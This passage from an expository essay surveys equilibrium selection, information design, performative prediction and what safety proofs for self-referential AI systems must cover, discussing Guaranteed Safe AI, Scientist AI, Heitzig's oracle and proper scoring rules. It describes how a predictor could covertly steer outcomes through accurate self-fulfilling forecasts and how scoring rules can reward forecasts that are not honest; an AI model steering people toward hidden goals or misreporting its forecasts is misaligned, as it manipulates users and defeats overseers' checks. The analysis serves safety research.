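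This method requires much more information about payoffs than the price of anarchy does, since the user must state each agent's goal exactly. Adding "and never collide" to the robots' goals would change which runs are equilibria. The guarantee also doesn't cover agents who are out of equilibrium. *Verification with Common Knowledge of Rationality for Graph Games* (2024) relaxes the equilibrium assumption and assumes only that the players are rational, know that the others are, and so on. This resembles Guesnerie's test of whether farmers can reach an equilibrium by reasoning.

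### Designing for the worst equilibrium

A designer can choose a system's rules so that all its equilibria are acceptable, instead of checking a given system. Economists call this full implementation. Partial implementation requires only that some equilibrium has the desired outcome. In the simplest Diamond–Dybvig model, deposit insurance achieves full implementation because depositors who don't need their money early then do better by waiting, whatever the others do. In the 1970s, Eric Maskin worked out which social goals a planner can fully implement when people know each other's preferences but the planner doesn't.

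A designer who can't change the rules may still be able to choose what people know. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024) explains that research on information design usually lets the designer pick the equilibrium as well as the information. Under adversarial selection, the designer expects the equilibrium that is worst for the designer.

For example, suppose two investors each decide whether to lend to a firm. Lending earns 2 if both lend and loses 1 if only one does, while not lending earns 0. There is a 1% chance that the firm has won a contract, in which case lending earns 2 whatever the other investor does. If a regulator publicly announces whether there is a contract, 99% of the time the announcement is that there is none, so both equilibria remain and the investors may both refuse to lend.

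Private messages can remove the bad equilibrium. The regulator picks a number k, which is 1 if the firm has the contract. Otherwise the regulator counts up from 2, stopping at each number with probability 1%, and k is the number where it stops. One investor, chosen by a coin toss, is told k and the other is told k + 1.

- An investor who hears 1 knows that the firm has the contract, and lends.
- An investor who hears 2 knows that the other heard either 1 or 3, with 1 slightly more likely. An investor who heard 1 will lend, so lending earns at least 0.5 on average.
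- An investor who hears 3 can repeat this reasoning about the one who heard 2, and the same applies to every higher number.

Both investors therefore lend in every equilibrium, even though the firm almost never has the contract.

Stephen Morris, Daisuke Oyama and Satoru Takahashi found the general condition for games with two actions in which acting becomes more attractive as more people act. If the recommendation to act reaches people one at a time, in a random order, each person must expect to gain by following it even if only those earlier in the order do so. In the example, an investor without the contract is equally likely to be first and lose 1 or second and earn 2, for an average gain of 0.5.

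If lending alone lost 3 instead of 1, that average would be −0.5. A regulator who could pick the equilibrium would then get lending all the time, whereas one who could not would be able to guarantee it with any probability below 5%, including the 1% with the contract, but not with 5% itself. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* notes that a limit that can be approached but not reached is typical of design against the worst equilibrium.

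The regulator has to know the payoffs and probabilities, and the investors have to understand the messages. The investors don't need correct beliefs about each other at the start, since the argument only eliminates bad choices. But the average value of k is 100, so they would often need about a hundred steps of reasoning, and people in experiments usually stop after a few. Experience might replace some of that reasoning. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1990 that in games where higher actions by some people encourage higher actions by others, people who adapt to past play end up between the lowest and highest equilibria.

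In such games the worst case is also easy to find if the designer prefers higher actions, because it is the smallest equilibrium, which always exists. *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria* (2024) uses this fact to choose which members of a network a policy should target. In Heitzig's startup example, the worst case is the forecast of 0.1.

*Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* (2025) gives a stronger result for large populations whose incentives all follow a single function, called a potential. If the potential is concave, meaning it has no separate peaks, a designer can choose what information players receive so that every equilibrium comes as close as desired to the best total payoff that any information could achieve. The result covers firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. Without a concave potential, the same approach may leave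 worse equilibria in place.

A designer can also hold information back. *Informational Puts* (2024) studies public information that arrives over time, including information released only if people leave the intended path. The paper requires that the designer still want to release it at that point, much as Bassetto required governments to be able to carry out their threats.

### Stable predictions without assumptions about people

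All these methods require some knowledge of what people want. Farina and Perdomo show that, even without this knowledge, a random mixture of the models from a no-regret algorithm is nearly stable.

In the proof, the developer deploys T models in turn and sees one data point after each. The no-regret property limits how much better any fixed model could have done on those T points. Each point is drawn at random from the distribution that the latest model produces, so sampling errors cancel out on average and the same limit applies to the underlying distributions. The mixture needs this second limit to be stable. The proof needs no assumption about how the data depend on the model.

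If the loss is convex, and its slope and the range of the parameters are both at most 1, gradient descent is stable to within 1.5/√T on average after T deployments, which is 0.015 for 10,000 deployments. With a strongly convex loss (γ = 1), the figure is about 0.0005. The main practical restriction is that these guarantees are for convex losses, which generally excludes neural networks.

The result also holds for several developers whose models affect each other's data, if each uses a no-regret algorithm. Earlier work required the squares of all their ratios εβ/γ to sum to less than 1, which ruled out even four developers with a ratio of 0.5 each. People's responses may also depend on every model deployed so far, and people don't have to be in equilibrium with each other.

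Stronger assumptions are still useful. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026) keep the limit on the ratios in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, which lets them put confidence intervals around a single stable model.

Stability is a much weaker guarantee than a bound on the price of anarchy. It limits the developer's regret but not the model's error, so even the least accurate model may be stable. Drivers without regret can't reach a comparably bad outcome, because the smoothness inequality limits how much their choices harm each other. A developer who knows nothing about how people respond has no such inequality. Farina and Perdomo leave open which kinds of response would make stable models accurate.

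## What a safety proof about a self-referential system must cover

To prove that an AI system is safe, a developer needs a limit on how bad the outcome can be. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee doesn't provide that limit, and to get it the developer usually has to model the people who will react to the system.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of powerful AI should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees, much as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. They think testing alone can't provide such guarantees, partly because conditions change after the test. For example, a self-driving car may cover a million miles safely in testing, but human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them.

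Their proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should over-approximate, allowing for more than can really happen. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand. They suggest that the world model instead contain a set of possible behaviours without probabilities, and that the verifier check the specification against each one.

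Progress since 2024 has been uneven. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research priority, but notes that world models with formal guarantees are still hard to build. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, objects that most work on world models focuses on physics, although AI can also do harm through the social world. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn their world models from experience in a form that a verifier can check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies of formal verification for agents built on language models. It finds that only run-time monitoring, which checks a system while it operates, is in commercial use, and that its guarantees cover only one or a few steps ahead. Such guarantees can miss problems with expectations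 that take longer to develop.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme along these lines, which Dalrymple started. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that the programme stopped selecting teams to develop specialised AI because general models were acquiring the necessary skills anyway. Ammann's revised plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18 million to verification tools. The programme had hoped for a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper", but Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely.

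The programme's applications will start with cybersecurity, where expectations cause less trouble. What people expect doesn't affect whether a firewall blocks a forbidden message. But Ammann also mentions balancing electricity grids and managing supply chains, where a forecast can change what people buy and sell.

### The argument for covering every reachable equilibrium

If people's expectations do matter, the theory of self-referential models has a consequence for safety proofs:

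1. People respond to the system's outputs, and their responses affect the outcomes that the specification concerns.
2. A model of those responses may have several equilibria.
3. A proof that the specification holds at one equilibrium doesn't show that it holds at the others.
4. Such a proof also doesn't determine which equilibrium occurs. That depends on what people believe at the start, how they revise their beliefs, and chance.
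5. The specification must therefore hold at every reachable equilibrium, meaning every equilibrium at which the system can arrive from the starting beliefs, learning rules and shocks that nobody has ruled out.

In Heitzig's startup example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are self-fulfilling. A specification that the chance of success be at least 0.5 holds at 0.9 but fails at 0.1, and an oracle that starts at 0.4 and keeps correcting its forecast ends up at 0.1. A verifier that considered only the equilibrium at 0.9 would still approve the oracle, and its proof would contain no mistake.

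The developer could repair the proof by restricting the first forecast. Since the feedback map is increasing, a forecast above 0.8 always produces a chance of success above 0.8. If the developer can show that the first forecast will be above 0.8, the proof doesn't have to cover 0.1, because repeated correction can't lead there.

Changing the map would also work. Suppose a grant raises the startup's chance of success by 0.1 after every forecast, up to a maximum of 1. Without the grant, the outcome falls below the forecast by at most 0.092, which happens at a forecast of about 0.41. With the grant, the outcome is higher than the forecast whenever the forecast is below 1, so the only equilibrium is 1 and the specification holds wherever people start. A grant that added only 0.05 would move the bad equilibrium from 0.1 to about 0.21 but not remove it.

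### Leaving out equilibria that people can't learn

A developer might shorten the list by dropping equilibria that aren't learnable. In the original startup example, this removes 0.8 but leaves 0.1, which is learnable, so it doesn't help. In other models it might leave only good equilibria, but the proof would then depend on an assumption about how people learn. In the crop market with steep negative feedback, for example, farmers reach the equilibrium if they average past prices but not if they expect last year's price to repeat.

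The system can also change how people learn. People who used to average past outcomes may start following the system's forecasts instead, so evidence from before deployment may not describe their behaviour afterwards. Ammann's plan includes run-time checks of whether new observations still fit the world model. These could detect the change, though perhaps only after expectations had moved far.

A proof that a specification holds in every equilibrium can also be misleading, because any specification passes if the model has no equilibrium, as in EVE's checks. In Perdomo and colleagues' example with no correct forecast, a developer could "prove" that the outcome is always 1, although it keeps returning to 0.

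### Unsafe paths and rare escapes

Even a good and unique equilibrium may take many rounds to reach. With the grant, an oracle that starts at 0.4 moves towards 1, but very slowly at first, because near 0.41 each outcome is less than 0.01 above the forecast. The first nine outcomes are all below 0.5, as are the first 21 if the oracle starts at 0.1. If each round is a different startup, the equilibrium does little to help the founders in those early rounds.

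If the specification must hold at all times, the verifier needs a region of beliefs that includes every possible starting belief, that the system can't leave, and in which the specification always holds. Without shocks, the forecasts from 0.8 to 1 form such a region for the original startup map. This kind of proof doesn't require a list of equilibria, and it covers the system's behavior before it settles as well as after.

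Shocks can push beliefs out of the region. If an escape from 0.9 is equally likely at any time, the average waits under constant-gain learning imply that the probability of an escape within a series of 1,000 startups is about 0.03% with a gain of 0.001 and more than 25% with a gain of 0.01. Escapes can happen with either gain, so no proof could rule them out. A proof could show that their probability is below 0.1% with the smaller gain, but it would have to state the length of the series and the largest gain it allows.

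Errors in the world model also accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a specification that covers n steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof within the model guarantees that the specification holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, this lower bound is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000.

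### Covering too much

A verifier could avoid the question of equilibrium by assuming nothing about how people behave. The proof would then cover every equilibrium, path and learning rule, but for many systems no useful guarantee would hold. For instance, depositors who may do anything can ruin Diamond's bank, so no proof could show that it survives.

It is more useful to ask how much model error a guarantee can tolerate. In the startup example with the grant, the outcome is always at least 0.008 above the forecast until the outcome reaches 1, so the guarantee holds if the model overstates the chance of success by less than 0.008. If the model overstates it by 0.01, a forecast of about 0.37 is again self-fulfilling and the specification fails. A grant that added 0.2 would cost more, but the guarantee would then hold even if the model were wrong by more than 0.1.

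Assumptions about what people want can also narrow the set of behaviours, as they do in rational verification and in bounds on the price of anarchy. The proof then depends on those assumptions, which seems acceptable if the developer states them and someone can check them. It is harder to defend a proof that leaves out a bad equilibrium only because the solver didn't find it.

### Choosing a forecast by audited criteria

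Two proposals from 2026 differ in how they handle questions with several self-fulfilling answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes "Scientist AI", a system built around a predictor meant to have no goals. The predictor learns to estimate probabilities from a fixed set of data, and its training never rewards it for what happens after it makes a prediction. Separate code, called the Scaffold, decides what to release.

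The predictor estimates how likely success is if the system announces q. Each q has one such estimate, so a choice between equilibria arises only when the Scaffold looks for a q that equals its own estimate. Bengio and colleagues require the Scaffold to choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the q with the lowest predicted probability of harm. If no q matches exactly, the Scaffold can announce one with a small mismatch.

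Bengio and colleagues use a random walk to show why the choice among self-fulfilling forecasts shouldn't be left to the predictor. A counter moves one step left or right each round, and any announced probability of a step to the right becomes the true probability if it is between 1/4 and 3/4. A predictor could steer the counter to position 5 by announcing 3/4 whenever the counter is left of that position and 1/4 whenever it is right of it. Every forecast would be accurate, so checking accuracy wouldn't reveal the steering. They argue that training which ignores the consequences of forecasts gives the predictor no reason to favour position 5 over its mirror image at −5, but acknowledge that this symmetry doesn't rule out steering towards the centre.

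In the startup example, the Scaffold's choice of forecast depends on how harm is defined. If the harm is that the startup fails, it would announce 0.9. But suppose the harm is that investors lose more than £1 million, and only an optimistic forecast attracts that much money. The same criterion would then favour 0.1.

The Scaffold also includes a guardrail, which withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit, compared with giving no answer. (The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).) With no forecast, the startup fails with probability 0.6. Announcing 0.1 raises this to 0.9, an increase of 1.8 in log-odds, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 would block the announcement. The chance of success would stay at 0.4, which doesn't meet the specification of 0.5. The guardrail limits only the harm that an answer adds, so it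 can't remove a danger that exists without one.

Answers that are each acceptable may also add up to a large effect. If 50 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.1, and the increases add up, a risk of 1% becomes 60%. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume that this doesn't happen. Their main theorem instead bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous before training, at any level of training loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that both numbers should be small, but nobody can compute either directly. The theorem also covers only one predictor, so it doesn't apply to markets in which several such systems respond to each other.

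### Reporting a set of forecasts

Heitzig wants a rule that determines a single report. His oracle reports the smallest self-consistent set of probabilities. A set is self-consistent if it contains exactly the probabilities that could result when people who receive the report may adopt any part of it as their own forecast or ignore it. Tarski's theorem, applied to sets instead of numbers, guarantees that a smallest such set exists.

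If the report has to be an interval, it is often easy to calculate. The feedback map must be continuous and never decreasing, and announcing a range must always lead to an outcome that some single value in the range would also produce. Heitzig proves that the interval then runs from the outcome with no forecast to the equilibrium that repeated forecasting reaches from there.

For the startup, the outcome is 0.4 with no forecast, and repeated forecasting brings it down to 0.1, so the oracle reports "between 0.1 and 0.4". Any single forecast in this range leads to an outcome between 0.1 and 0.31, and ignoring the report leads to 0.4, so the report stays true however people use it.

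This interval contains every value that the oracle can reach by repeated correction from 0.4, which is close to what a safety proof must cover. It shows that the specification of 0.5 fails. But the interval depends heavily on the starting value, which is the chance of success with no forecast. If that chance were 0.79, the interval would run from 0.1 to 0.79, and if it were 0.81, the interval would run from 0.81 to 0.9. A verifier who couldn't tell these two cases apart would have to cover both. Heitzig also defines an "even-handed" version of the report that includes every self-fulfilling forecast. For the startup, this version runs from 0.1 to 0.9. It is safer when nobody knows the starting value, but it gives the founder very little information.

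The condition on ranges can fail because people may react to ambiguity itself. In Heitzig's example, a wide range unsettles the founder and pulls the outcome towards 0.4. If the report doesn't have to be an interval, the smallest self-consistent set then has gaps. It contains everything from 0.1 to about 0.26, plus scattered points such as 0.27, 0.31 and 0.4, and still leaves out 0.8 and 0.9. Heitzig attributes the gaps to the founder's reaction to ambiguity. If the report must be an interval, the gaps close and the answer is again 0.1 to 0.4, because every reaction to a range inside that interval is an average of values inside it.

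A stronger reaction to ambiguity would do more damage. Suppose that any range wider than 0.2 prompts a public fund to step in, which raises the chance of success to 0.85, while a narrower range has the same effect as a forecast of its midpoint. Reporting "between 0.1 and 0.4" would then make the report false. A smallest self-consistent interval still exists, but it must include 0.85, which in turn forces it to include everything up to 0.9. A verifier who had studied only the effects of single forecasts would wrongly conclude that the chance of success could not reach 0.9.

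Heitzig's neutrality can also lead to worse outcomes. In his example, announcing the interval from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the startup's chance of success to about 0.22, whereas Bengio and colleagues' criterion could have led to 0.9. His rule prevents the oracle from steering the founder towards a hidden goal, but also from helping her. Whether the protection matters more than the help probably depends on how far people trust the criteria and those who audit them. Heitzig suggests that the Scaffold could use his rule as one of its criteria, although it would then have to release a set instead of a single answer.

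Both proposals need accurate predictions of how people would react to announcements that nobody makes. These predictions can't be tested directly against data, because outcomes are observed only for the announcement that is made. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, and it affects any proof that relies on a map built from these predictions.

### Scoring rules for forecasts that change outcomes

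Rewarding accuracy does not guarantee honest forecasts when a forecast can affect the outcome. A strictly proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score only when they report what they believe, provided that the report doesn't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that without this condition, for every such rule there are cases with exactly one self-fulfilling forecast in which a different forecast scores better. This can happen even when the feedback map is a contraction.

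The startup example has the same problem. If the oracle announces 0, the startup succeeds with probability 0.05, and the average squared error is 0.05, compared with 0.09 for the self-fulfilling forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9. Announcing 1 gives the same error, because the startup then fails with probability 0.05. An oracle that minimised this error would therefore announce certain failure or certain success, even though neither forecast would be correct.

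For events with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that bring the best report as close as desired to the resulting probability, provided the designer knows how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast. However, these rules must penalize an error near one probability far more than the same error near another. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the gap between the best report and the resulting probabilities arbitrarily small in every case. In simulations with five outcomes and a standard quadratic rule, the gap averaged 0.10.

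The rules that work for two outcomes still favour some self-fulfilling forecasts over others. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts the probability of a bank run, where 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-fulfilling. Their exponential rule gives its highest score at one end of the scale, so the AI would forecast about 10% or 90%, depending on which outcome the designer had listed first. A designer could use this to favour the forecast that leads to fewer runs, but that is also a choice between equilibria and needs the same scrutiny as the Scaffold's criteria.

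Another approach is retraining, which fits each new forecast to the outcomes of the previous one. Under suitable conditions, retraining leads to a self-fulfilling forecast without giving the system any reason to prefer one such forecast over another. Oesterheld and colleagues think such a system could be safer, but the starting point determines which forecast it reaches. In the startup case, an oracle retrained from a starting forecast of 0.4 would end at 0.1. Its forecast would be honest and accurate, but the startup would still fall short of the required 0.5.
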